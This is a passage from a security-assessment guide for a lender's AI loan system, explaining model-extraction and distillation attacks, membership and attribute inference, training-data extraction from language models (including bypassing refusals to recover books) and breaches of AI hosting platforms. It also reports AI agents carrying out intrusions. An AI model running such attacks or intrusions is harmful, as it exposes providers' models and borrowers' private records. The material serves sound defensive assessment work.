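| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

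OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices were nearly identical to the real ones once the researchers had corrected for G. Recovering both cost less than $20. The researchers did not extract W for the other three models, to keep the weights secure, and at OpenAI's request they withheld the dimensions of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used a similar method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's dimension at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

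This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about a deployed transformer, but the final layer is a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested, W has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the model's 65 billion weights. The other layers stayed hidden, and the researchers saw no obvious way to reach them, because the simple algebra above doesn't work on the nonlinear earlier layers. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing W. The hidden dimension gives competitors a hint about the model's total size, which laboratories often keep secret, but it would not help anyone run the model or predict which payslips the model will misread.

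### Which interfaces still allow the attack

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either to block the attack or to make it more expensive. The attack can still work when log-probabilities are hidden, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, then use the bias to work out how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Removing the bias setting stops the attack, but honest customers lose a useful tool. The researchers suggest a compromise that lets customers ban tokens but not adjust their bias by degrees.

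It is hard to say in general whether the attack works today, because the settings vary by model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, a 2025 paper on recovering hidden prompts, describes OpenAI's interface as still offering the bias and the top token's log-probability. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, still documented both settings in May 2026. But its 2025 documentation lists both as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error returned for a log-probability request to such a model. The 2024 attack should therefore fail on reasoning models and may still work on some others. An assessor has to check the settings of the exact model the lender uses.

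Many interfaces still return some log-probabilities. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return the top 20, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 as the usual maximum. Without a bias setting, repeating a prompt mostly returns the same 20 tokens, but the rank argument needs thousands of logits for each prompt.

A newer attack, NightVision, gets around this with brute-force sampling. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an interface that shows only the log-probability of the token the model picked. The attack sends prompts such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, which make the model spread its probability over a very wide range of tokens. It samples each prompt up to a million times, collects log-probabilities for a large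 set of tokens that appear under many of the prompts, and estimates d from the rank.

Researchers have estimated the number of layers from response times, a side channel. When a prompt is very long, the time a model takes to read it is roughly proportional to the product of the number of layers, the square of the prompt's length and the hidden dimension d. The attacker knows the length and has an estimate of d, so he can solve for the number of layers after calibrating the formula on open models.

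The estimates are rough. Across 32 open models, the average error for d was 23 percent, and the attack found d exactly for only four. For models with at least three billion weights, the average error in the number of layers was about 53 percent, even when the attacker knew d. An error of that size would put a 32-layer model at about 15 or 49 layers. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens, between 12 and 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost $400,000 and produce an approximate description of the model but none of its weights. Ellis and colleagues did not test commercial services, where varying loads and hardware would make the timings harder to interpret. The first step would also fail on any model that returns no log-probabilities.

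A lender that runs its own model server may expose more than a laboratory does. *What do your logits know?* points out that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, can return any number of logits. This hardly matters for the weights of an unmodified open model, which anyone can download. If the lender has trained the model further on its own data, it should switch off these outputs for every caller that does not need them.

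Restricting the outputs also makes it harder for customers to check which model they are using. Finlayson and colleagues found that someone with the full outputs can identify which model produced them and detect certain kinds of updates. A lender could use this method to check whether its provider had quietly replaced the model the lender tested. If the provider hides the logits, the lender needs another check, such as running a fixed set of test payslips every week.

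### Imitating a model without its weights

Distillation copies a language model by training a new model on the original's answers, which is the usual way to copy a neural network. It doesn't require logits. The new model can have a different size and design, and its weights will be different even where its answers are the same.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the prompts concerned coding and tool use, but DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. A laboratory can use such grades to train its own model, so a model's judgments can be copied as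 well as its prose. The written reasoning is better training material than the answers alone.

According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from resellers because the company does not sell Claude in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with unrelated customers' requests. The accounts in the accusation averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary busy customer could reach, so a limit per account would not have caught them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

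Anthropic is well placed to count the exchanges on its own service, but its claims about who was behind them are harder to check. It says it identified the laboratories with high confidence through network addresses, account details and information from industry partners. The post does not include this evidence or measure how much the rivals' models improved. Anthropic also competes with all three laboratories and uses the post to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. The accusation may still be true, but the traffic figures deserve more trust than the claim that the rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

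OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a letter to the US House committee on China. It described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American labs, including by new methods of concealment (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy followed on 23 April 2026 with a memorandum to federal agencies, NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the office mainly accused foreign entities, principally based in China, of industrial-scale distillation using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Defense One notes that the memorandum names no companies. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that the memorandum promised to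 share intelligence with American AI companies, and the article names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the office's director, wrote that distilled products could appear to match the originals on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, which implies that the copies may be weaker than they look.

### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to how the three firms got access and what they did with the answers. Fortune (2026) describes the alleged offence as a violation of corporate law, but the statement it quotes mentions only terms of service and regional access restrictions.

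Anthropic's post includes no reply from the three firms. A commentary on the wider dispute, published by Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the accusations as a new round of technology controls and argues that they reflect American unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open models. That unease may explain why Washington took up the issue, but this argument does not answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

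Breach of terms is the easiest charge to support on the published evidence. Opening accounts under false pretences to get around a ban would break most providers' contracts, whatever the customer then did with the answers. "Theft" fits less well, because Anthropic kept its weights and the laboratories paid for at least some of the answers through resellers. American politicians use the word anyway. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The bill would create a public list of those responsible for extraction attacks and authorise sanctions against them.

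A lender that gives a broker access to its model should settle in their contract whether the broker may train another model on its answers. A ban would not stop a criminal, but it would give the lender a clear claim against a business partner.

### Looking for copying in the traffic

A single distillation prompt looks like any other request, so providers look for patterns across many of them. Anthropic lists three signs: a huge volume of requests in a few narrow areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be especially useful for training. It says it has built tools that link accounts acting together and automated classifiers that detect such patterns, but it gives no error rates.

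Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, do give error rates for a method of their own. Their detector takes a batch of 1,500 requests and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests get similar numbers. It then compares the batch with batches of normal traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

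MMD² = similarity within the batch + similarity within normal traffic − 2 × similarity between the two

Each term is an average over pairs of requests. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, and the batch looks normal. Repetitive requests on an unusual subject might have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other but only 0.5 to normal traffic, which gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.4. The researchers compared normal batches with one another and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, so the provider needs no examples of attacks.

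The researchers tested 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, based on four published extraction methods. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of normal batches and caught every batch containing only attack requests. When attack requests made up 10 percent of a batch, it caught 93.7 percent of the batches, and at 5 percent it caught 59.0 percent. A rival method caught 70.5 percent at the 5 percent level but wrongly flagged 14.2 percent of normal batches.

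The difference in false alarms matters on a large platform. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 batches a day, of which 20 contain 5 percent attack traffic. The MMD detector would catch about 12 of these and raise about 30 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. The rival method would catch about 14 but raise more than 1,400.

An attacker can try to evade detection by choosing requests that look more normal. In one test, this reduced detection at the 5 percent level from 84 to 70 percent, but it also lowered the stolen copy's accuracy from 76 to 67 percent. Slow attacks could do more damage by contaminating the sample of normal traffic that the detector uses for comparison. When attack requests made up 1 percent of that sample, detection at the 5 percent level fell from 59.7 to 31.0 percent. When they made up 5 percent, the detector flagged 62.7 percent of clean batches, which would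 make it useless.

These results come from public data sets, mostly with narrow tasks such as classifying film reviews or answering questions about a passage. Normal traffic on a general chat service is much more varied. The resellers Anthropic described also mixed attack requests with those of other customers, so attacks could make up far less than 5 percent of a batch drawn from the whole service. The detector would probably work better on groups of accounts that the provider already suspects are connected, but small groups may not send enough requests. In a smaller test on five of the pairings, which used batches of 100 requests instead of 1,500, the detection rate was only 1.2 percent when attacks made up 5 percent of the batch.

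Such a system may flag the lender itself, because sending thousands of payslips with the same prompt matches two of Anthropic's three signs. A mistaken block would stop the lender from processing applications, so it should use properly registered accounts, describe its use to the provider and agree on whom to contact to get a block lifted quickly.

### General and fine-tuned models at the lender

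If a rival laboratory distils the general model that reads the lender's payslips, it gets a model that may read payslips about as well. It does not get the lender's prompt, policy pages or cut-offs, because those were never in the general model's weights. Whether an outsider can get the prompt is covered later with the other decision steps. A forger could test fake payslips on the imitation, but could do this just as well by buying access to the original. The campaigns of 2026 therefore mainly concern the lender's supplier.

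The situation changes if the lender fine-tunes a model, that is, trains an existing one further on its own examples. Suppose it uses 20,000 past decisions by loan officers to train a language model to recommend approval or refusal in cases between the two cut-offs. The officers' criteria, including their unwritten habits, then influence the weights and therefore the recommendations. An attacker who can submit invented applications and see the recommendations can train his own model on the results.

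The copy would probably be imperfect. In the film-review test by Liu and colleagues, the copy made without trying to avoid detection agreed with the original 78 percent of the time, on a task with two possible answers. Loan applications may be easier or harder to copy than film reviews, and an attacker with more queries might do better. But, as with the scoring model, a fraud ring only needs the copy to be right about the type of false applicant the ring uses.

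How serious this is depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can use only the loan form gets one outcome per application, often after an officer has confirmed or overruled the model's recommendation. An employee or broker who can query the fine-tuned model directly could collect thousands of recommendations in a day. The assessor should therefore list the fine-tuned model separately among the places where the system returns an answer. The lender can reduce what a copy would reveal by keeping fixed rules and cut-offs in its own software and out of the training examples. The lender should also give the model's credential only to the program that submits real applications.

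## Testing whether answers reveal the records used in training

An attacker who copies the lender's models learns how the lender decides. The answers used to copy the models may also expose the people whose records were used to train them. Neither attack requires breaking into the lender's systems, although a thief who stole the stored data set would not need to infer anything.

Suppose one of those people borrowed €5,000 four years ago and stopped paying. An attacker could try to learn three things about him from a model's answers, and each needs its own test:

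- **Membership inference** is working out whether his record was in the training data.
- **Attribute inference** is working out an unknown field in his record, such as his income, from the fields the attacker already has.
- **Training-data extraction** is getting the model to produce the record itself. It depends on memorisation, a model's retention of training examples closely enough that it can reproduce them.

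The harm from learning only that someone's record is in a data set depends on what the people in it have in common. An old loan is not very sensitive, but membership in a data set of defaulters would reveal that a person had defaulted. Rotterdam's training data covered only people the city had investigated, so membership would reveal the investigation. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that someone has the disease.

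### Comparing models trained with and without one record

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on the training records, so a model tends to fit those records better than new ones. If the lender's model is unusually confident that the man would default, it may have been trained on his record. But he may just be an obvious bad risk. To tell which explanation is right, the attacker needs to know what the model would have answered without the man's record.

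*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2016) introduced an attack that estimates whether a record was used to train a model. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data and uses them to train "shadow models" that imitate the target, ideally on the same hosted service. Because the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, he can label its outputs "in" or "out" and train another model to tell the two apart. He then applies that model to the target's outputs.

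A stronger version looks at one record at a time. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, call it the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. It has four steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the target record and half without.
2. Take each shadow model's confidence in the record's true outcome and convert it to log-odds.
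3. Fit one bell curve to the "in" values and another to the "out" values.
4. Query the real model about the record and compare how likely its answer is under each curve.

With invented numbers, suppose the shadow models trained without the man's record average log-odds of 0.5 (a confidence of 0.62) and those trained with it average 2.0 (0.88). Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lender's model answers 0.82, or log-odds of 1.5, which is 0.5 from the "in" average and 1.0 from the "out" average. The height of a bell curve is proportional to exp(−distance² / (2 × standard deviation²)), so

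likelihood ratio = exp(−0.5² / 0.5) / exp(−1.0² / 0.5) = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5

The model's answer is 4.5 times as likely if the man's record was in the training data.

The attacker must already have the record, including its outcome, and enough similar data to train the shadow models. Computing power is less of an obstacle for small models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests. Their small image classifiers took six minutes each to train, so training all 256 took about a day.

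### How many accusations are right

Even with a ratio of 4.5, a person is unlikely to be in the training data if few of the candidates are. Suppose the attacker has a list of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members, meaning that their records were used in training. Before any query, the odds that a given person is a member are 1 to 99. The man's answer raises his odds to 4.5 to 99, a chance of about 4 percent.

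The same arithmetic applies to a whole attack. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it accuses, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it accuses. If π is the share of candidates who are members, then

share of accusations that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

| | Broad attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 10% |
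| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Members accused | 600 | 100 |
| Non-members accused | 39,600 | 99 |
| Accusations that are right | 1.5% | 50% |

Early research mostly reported average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. The broad attack scores 60 percent on that measure and the selective attack scores 55 percent, even though the broad attack is nearly useless.

Carlini and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They attacked a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small photographs. The simplest attack labels the records the model fits best as members of the training set, and its average accuracy was about 60 percent. Among the 1 percent of photographs that the model fitted best, it was right only 48 percent of the time. The researchers therefore proposed judging attacks by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate,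 such as 0.1 percent. At that rate, the method of Shokri and colleagues identified 0.3 percent of members and LiRA identified 8.4 percent, although their average accuracies were close, at 59.6 and 63.8 percent. Yeom and colleagues had reported in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) that a simple threshold came surprisingly close to the accuracy of the method of Shokri and colleagues. That is true of average accuracy, but neither attack is much use for identifying individual members.

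An assessor who receives a vendor's privacy test should ask for the true-positive rate at 0.1 percent false positives, then redo the calculation with a realistic share of members. That share can be large. If a broker sent the lender 2,000 customers and half of them ended up in the training data, the share among those customers is 50 percent, and 99 percent of the selective attack's accusations would be correct.

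### What careful training changes

LiRA did well partly because the models it attacked were overconfident about their training records. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the attack on models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, a model's tendency to learn the quirks of its training records. Developers already have reason to use these measures because they help models handle new cases. The researchers also tested models first trained on a large set of other images. The table gives LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1 percent false positives.

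| Model | Accuracy on new cases | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original training | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting and earlier training on other images | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| Purchase-100, original training | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, less overfitting | 93.2% | 0.8% |

Purchase-100 contains 197,324 shopping records with 600 features each, so it resembles a lender's data more than photographs do. Carlini and colleagues consider the dataset too simple to draw general lessons from. The model here was also a neural network, not a regression.

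These figures still favour the attacker, because the researchers set the accusation threshold knowing which records were the target's members. A real attacker has to set it on shadow models and hope that it also works on the target. When Jebreel and colleagues did this for the second CIFAR-10 model in the table, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001 percent but got 0.033 percent on average. With 1 percent of candidates as members, 67 percent of accusations were right on average, but the standard deviation across target models was 35 percentage points. Repeating the whole procedure also flagged largely different records. The researchers conclude that such results are weak evidence about any one person. They add that moderate precision can still provide targets for further investigation, and being right two times in three might well be enough for blackmail.

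Jebreel and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require running an attack. A record's loss is −ln(p), where p is the model's confidence in the true outcome. The assessor divides the average loss on new records by the average loss on training records. The original CIFAR-10 model had a ratio of 71, although its accuracy was only about six points lower on new photographs than on training ones. Reducing overfitting brought the ratio down to 1.9. In their experiments the ratio correlated strongly with LiRA's success, and a lender could calculate it in minutes. The ratio is a rough guide, since the original Purchase-100 model had a ratio of only 1.7 and LiRA still found 4.5 percent of its training records.

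### Working out a missing field

Attribute inference uses a model's answers to work out a missing field in a person's record. The usual method tries each possible value and keeps the one that best fits the answers. This can seem worse than membership inference because it reveals something new about the person, but an attacker can often guess the field without the model. For example, an attacker who knows someone's job, age and district can estimate their income fairly well with ordinary statistics. Statisticians call this imputation and have long used it to fill gaps in surveys.

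*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared these attacks with imputation on large sets of real records. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks, two of them from earlier papers, in three of four tests. The best attack that used only the model's answers was about as accurate as imputation, and it worked equally well on people who were not in the training data. The apparent leak of individual records came mostly from patterns the model had learned about the population.

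That objection depends on the attacker already having plenty of data about the population. Jayaraman and Evans also tested attackers with less data. Each attacker names the 100 people he is most confident are Hispanic, and the table shows how many of them actually are Hispanic.

| Records the attacker starts with | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Attack using the model's answers | 60 | 42 | 33 |
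| Attack using the model's weights | 64 | 51 | 50 |

An attacker with only 50 records of his own gains a little from the model's answers and a lot from its weights. The attack on the weights looks for the parts of a neural network that respond most strongly to the sensitive value, and it identified some people whom imputation would have missed. So the objection holds fairly well for an attacker with query access and good statistics, but not for one who has the model file. An accurate guess can also harm a person even if her record was left out of the training data.

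A different leak occurs when the attacker has the person's score. If he has copied the lender's three-feature model and knows two of an applicant's features, he can work out the third from her score, just as he could from a detailed explanation letter. This works whether or not her record was in the training data. The remedy is to keep her score private.

### Membership tests on language models

Training shadow models takes little compute for a credit score but a great deal for a language model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well the attack can work on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on public web text and ran LiRA against them, with 128 shadow models for each main test.

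The measure of success was AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random text from the training data above a random text left out of it. Guessing gives 0.5. When each model was trained for one pass on an amount of text suited to its size, AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. Repeating the training text made the attack stronger. A model trained twice on half the text had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for one trained once on all of it. Another model's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes, although the extra passes did not reliably improve the attack at the lowest false-positive rates.

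Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked highest for one model, 713 were in its training data, as were half of all the candidates. If only 1 percent of the candidates had been, the same ranking would have been right about 2.4 percent of the time. An outsider is also unlikely to be able to train 128 copies of a commercial model, and attacks that avoid this step often barely beat guessing. Membership inference is therefore a minor risk for the laboratory model that reads the payslips. It can expose the payslips only if the laboratory trains on them, which the lender's contract should forbid.

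### Text that models reproduce

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the model would reproduce the members they had identified, and it almost never did. Even the easiest passage would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of being reproduced. A low membership risk is therefore weak evidence about extraction risk, and an assessor has to test for both.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known extraction in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They first questioned the model behind ChatGPT in the ordinary way and found almost no training text in its answers. They then made it abandon its chat style, and it produced training text 150 times as often. For $200 they collected over 10,000 unique passages that also appeared word for word in nine terabytes of public web data. Of the outputs they tested for personal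 information, 16.9 percent contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. They told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The method did not work on any other commercial model they tried, but it showed that a model can have memorised more than its ordinary answers reveal.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models from 2025 would reproduce published books. They supplied a short opening from a book, asked for the rest piece by piece, and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

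| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation | Had to bypass refusals at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $120 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the results cannot be used to rank them. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised. Most of their attempts recovered 10 percent or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training, and every attempt failed.

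Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025, and the first three acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, though the researchers do not say their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

A famous novel is a much easier target than a payslip because it probably appears in the training data many times, and the attacker can check the output against a printed copy. An invented bank balance looks just like a memorised one. Rare or unusual text is still at risk, however, and customer files are full of it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, report that models disproportionately memorise unique, rare or unusually formatted text,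 and that email addresses and phone numbers are particularly exposed.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

The defences so far make known attacks weaker. Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes what training is likely to produce. For any set of possible results S,

P(result in S, with the record) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result in S, without it) + δ

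The developer chooses ε, where a smaller value means more privacy, and δ, a very small allowance for failure. The attacker's decision to accuse someone depends on the result of training, so the same limit applies to it:

true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.1, or about 0.27 percent. On the list of 100,000 people, the attacker could expect to correctly identify at most about three members while wrongly flagging 99 other people. These limits hold even if he has the model's weights and every other training record.

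The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 3 the limit is 2 percent, and at ε = 7 this formula sets no limit, because exp(7) × 0.1 percent is more than 100 percent. The protection also depends on what counts as one record. A borrower with three loans in the data has three records, so a model with ε = 1 per record protects her only as well as ε = 3, unless the lender treats all her loans as one record.

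For neural networks, the usual method limits how far each record can move the weights in a training step and then adds random noise. Adding noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. For example, to publish a default rate with ε = 1, a lender could add noise that typically shifts the number of defaulters by about one. Among 10,000 borrowers with 2,000 defaults, the rate would stay at about 20 percent, but among ten borrowers with two defaults, it might come out as 10 or 30 percent. The model may already be least accurate for these small groups.

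Carlini and colleagues call differential privacy the most widely deployed technique for making neural networks private. Jebreel and colleagues say that the computation it requires and its inevitable loss of accuracy restrict its use in practice. Both claims can be true if most developers use no privacy technique. A developer who raises ε to recover accuracy may be left with a guarantee that means very little. An assessor should therefore ask for the value of ε rather than rely on the label "differentially private".

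Jayaraman and Evans found that differential privacy did not stop attribute inference, because the attacks use patterns across the whole population that an accurate model has to learn.

### The lender's small regression

The scoring model has three weights and an intercept. If the lender trained it on 10,000 past loans, each loan had very little influence. A standard approximation for logistic regression shows how little. On average, a record's share of influence on its own prediction, called its leverage, is the number of fitted values divided by the number of records:

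4 / 10,000 = 0.0004

Adding a record to the training data moves the log-odds of its true outcome by about the leverage divided by the probability the model gave that outcome. Suppose a model trained without a past borrower gives him an 11 percent chance of default, and he did default. With a leverage of 0.0004, including him raises his log-odds of default by 0.0004 / 0.11 = 0.0036, so his score goes from 0.1100 to about 0.1104. Models trained on different samples of 10,000 loans would differ by about 0.006 in their scores for him, roughly seventeen times as much. LiRA's two curves would therefore overlap almost completely, and rounding the score to two decimals would usually hide the effect of including him.

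Some records are exceptions to the average. Suppose the lender adds a feature for each employer, and only one past borrower worked at a certain firm. That feature's weight then depends on him alone, and its sign shows whether he repaid. Anyone who copies the model through its answers can learn this. A decision tree has the same weakness if a leaf contains a single training record. The lender should merge rare categories, set a minimum number of records per category or leaf, and check the loss ratio. With those steps, membership inference against this model is a low risk, and differential privacy would add little protection unless the lender plans to publish the weights.

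### A language model fine-tuned on customer files

The language model that the lender fine-tuned on 20,000 decisions by loan officers needs much more caution. It has far more weights than training records, and the records are text. If the lender left names, employers and account numbers in the files, the model may have learned some of them. Fine-tuning also usually repeats the data several times, and Hayes and colleagues found in their tests that this made membership inference easier.

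The image tests by Jebreel and colleagues were more reassuring, because models that had already learned from other data exposed fewer of their fine-tuning records than models trained from scratch. But a language model can write out a customer's address, while an image classifier only returns a label. Neither team tested a language model fine-tuned on customer files, so the lender has to test its own.

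The lender also cannot rely on the refusals that the original developer trained into the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 activated word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. The researchers fine-tuned each model on some of an author's books, then gave it plot summaries from other books that they had held back. The recalled text came from the models' original training, so the experiment doesn't show that customer files would leak. It does suggest that a model that refuses to recite training text before fine-tuning may recite it afterwards.

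The lender can test for memorisation directly by adding 50 invented customer files, each with a random reference number, to the training data of a test copy of the model. After training, it gives the model the start of each file and compares the probability the model assigns to the true number with those it assigns to 999 other random numbers. If the model has memorised nothing, the true number should rank first in about one file in a thousand. Three first-place rankings out of 50 would be very hard to explain by chance. Planting some files once and others five times would show how much duplication affects memorisation. Finding no memorisation is weaker evidence than finding some, because a cleverer attack might still succeed.

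The cheapest remedy comes before training. The lender can replace borrowers' names and account numbers with placeholders, since a recommendation to approve or refuse should not depend on either. It can also delete duplicate files and train with as few passes over the data as accuracy allows. Details that the model needs only occasionally can stay in a database, and the software can add them to the prompt only for the case that needs them. Placeholders don't make the files anonymous, because an unusual job in a small town may be enough to identify someone.

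An applicant who sees only "approved" or "declined" cannot make the model reproduce a file, but an employee or broker who can type free text into it might be able to. If the planted files appear in the model's answers, the lender should remove that free-text access at once and retrain the model on cleaned files, because an output filter would catch only the details someone had thought to list.

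## Checking whether the hosting platform can be broken into

An intruder in the hosting platform can copy the files directly, while an attacker with only query access has to reconstruct a model or a record from the answers to queries. For the lender, those files include the scoring model it keeps on a shared platform, the language model it fine-tuned, and the payslips it sends to the laboratory.

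A hosted AI platform has the weak points of any large website and a few of its own. It opens files that customers upload, some of which can contain code. Many customers share the same graphics processors, the chips that do most of a large model's arithmetic, because the chips are too expensive to leave idle. The programs that run customers' jobs, called workers, have credentials for the storage that holds models and data. An attacker can therefore use a malicious file to get into a worker, then use the worker's credentials to reach other customers' models and data.

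The lender can attack its own servers as hard as it likes, but it needs permission to attack someone else's platform. Much of this part of the assessment therefore consists of questioning the provider and studying past break-ins.

### Files that run code when opened

Python, the programming language behind most machine learning, has a file format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and Python runs them when it loads the file. Loading a stranger's model from a pickle file may therefore run the stranger's code. A newer format called safetensors holds only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, so the file contains nothing to run.

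Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, scans pickle files for suspicious instructions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the scanner had missed. Their files were deliberately broken partway through. The scanner stopped with an error, but Python runs the instructions in order, so it would have run the malicious ones before reaching the damage.

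Storing the weights safely doesn't help if the attack is in another file. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face, with a loading script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. The program that opens the files can also be vulnerable. Rankiteo, a company that scores security incidents, lists CVE-2026-4372, a critical code-execution flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models.

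The lender also accepts files from strangers, because every loan applicant uploads payslips. If the software that opens PDF files has a flaw, someone posing as an applicant could exploit it without reaching the language model. The assessor should list each program that opens files from outsiders, then find out what else that program can read.

### From one tenant's job to another tenant's data

In 2024 Wiz, a cloud-security company, showed how far a customer could break into three AI platforms by running hostile jobs through ordinary accounts. Its researchers reported the problems to the companies, which fixed them before Wiz published its findings.

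| Platform | What the researchers ran | What they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A pickle model that ran code when the platform loaded it | The machine's credentials, and a route towards other customers' models |
| Replicate | A model packaged with hostile code | A shared queue, where they could read and change other customers' requests and answers |
| SAP AI Core | A training job that got around network restrictions | Customers' private AI files and cloud credentials, and administrator rights |

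The Replicate flaw matters most for the integrity of a decision. An attacker with access to such a queue could change the loan applicant's score from 0.11 to 0.05 on its way back to the lender. The model's weights and the lender's cut-offs would stay the same, and the lender's log would show an ordinary approval.

Many platforms separate tenants with containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs and limits its access to the rest of the machine, but all containers on a machine share the same core operating system. In July 2025 Wiz described a flaw in the software that gives containers access to Nvidia's graphics processors. An attacker could use it to take over the whole machine, including other tenants' jobs, with a three-line container definition. A month later Wiz described a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's program for serving models, that could let an outsider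 without credentials steal models or alter their answers. Nvidia had fixes ready in both cases, and Wiz presented the flaws as research findings, not as attacks it had seen.

Criminals have exploited a flaw in Marimo, a notebook program in which data scientists write and run code. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports a finding by the security company Sysdig that on 10 May 2026 an intruder entered a public Marimo notebook and took two cloud credentials from its machine. The intruder used them to get another key, then reached a database and copied it less than an hour after breaking in. Sysdig believes an AI agent ran the later steps. A lender's analysts may well use such a notebook to build the scoring model, so the assessment should cover it even though it plays no part in live decisions.

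Attackers can also break into a tenant's systems when the platform itself is secure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Anyone on the internet could send work to that program without a credential. The agents gained full control inside the customer's container, but Modal said they did not get through its isolation. The lender could be exposed in the same way if it put an unprotected test server on a secure platform.

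### Databases and model servers left open

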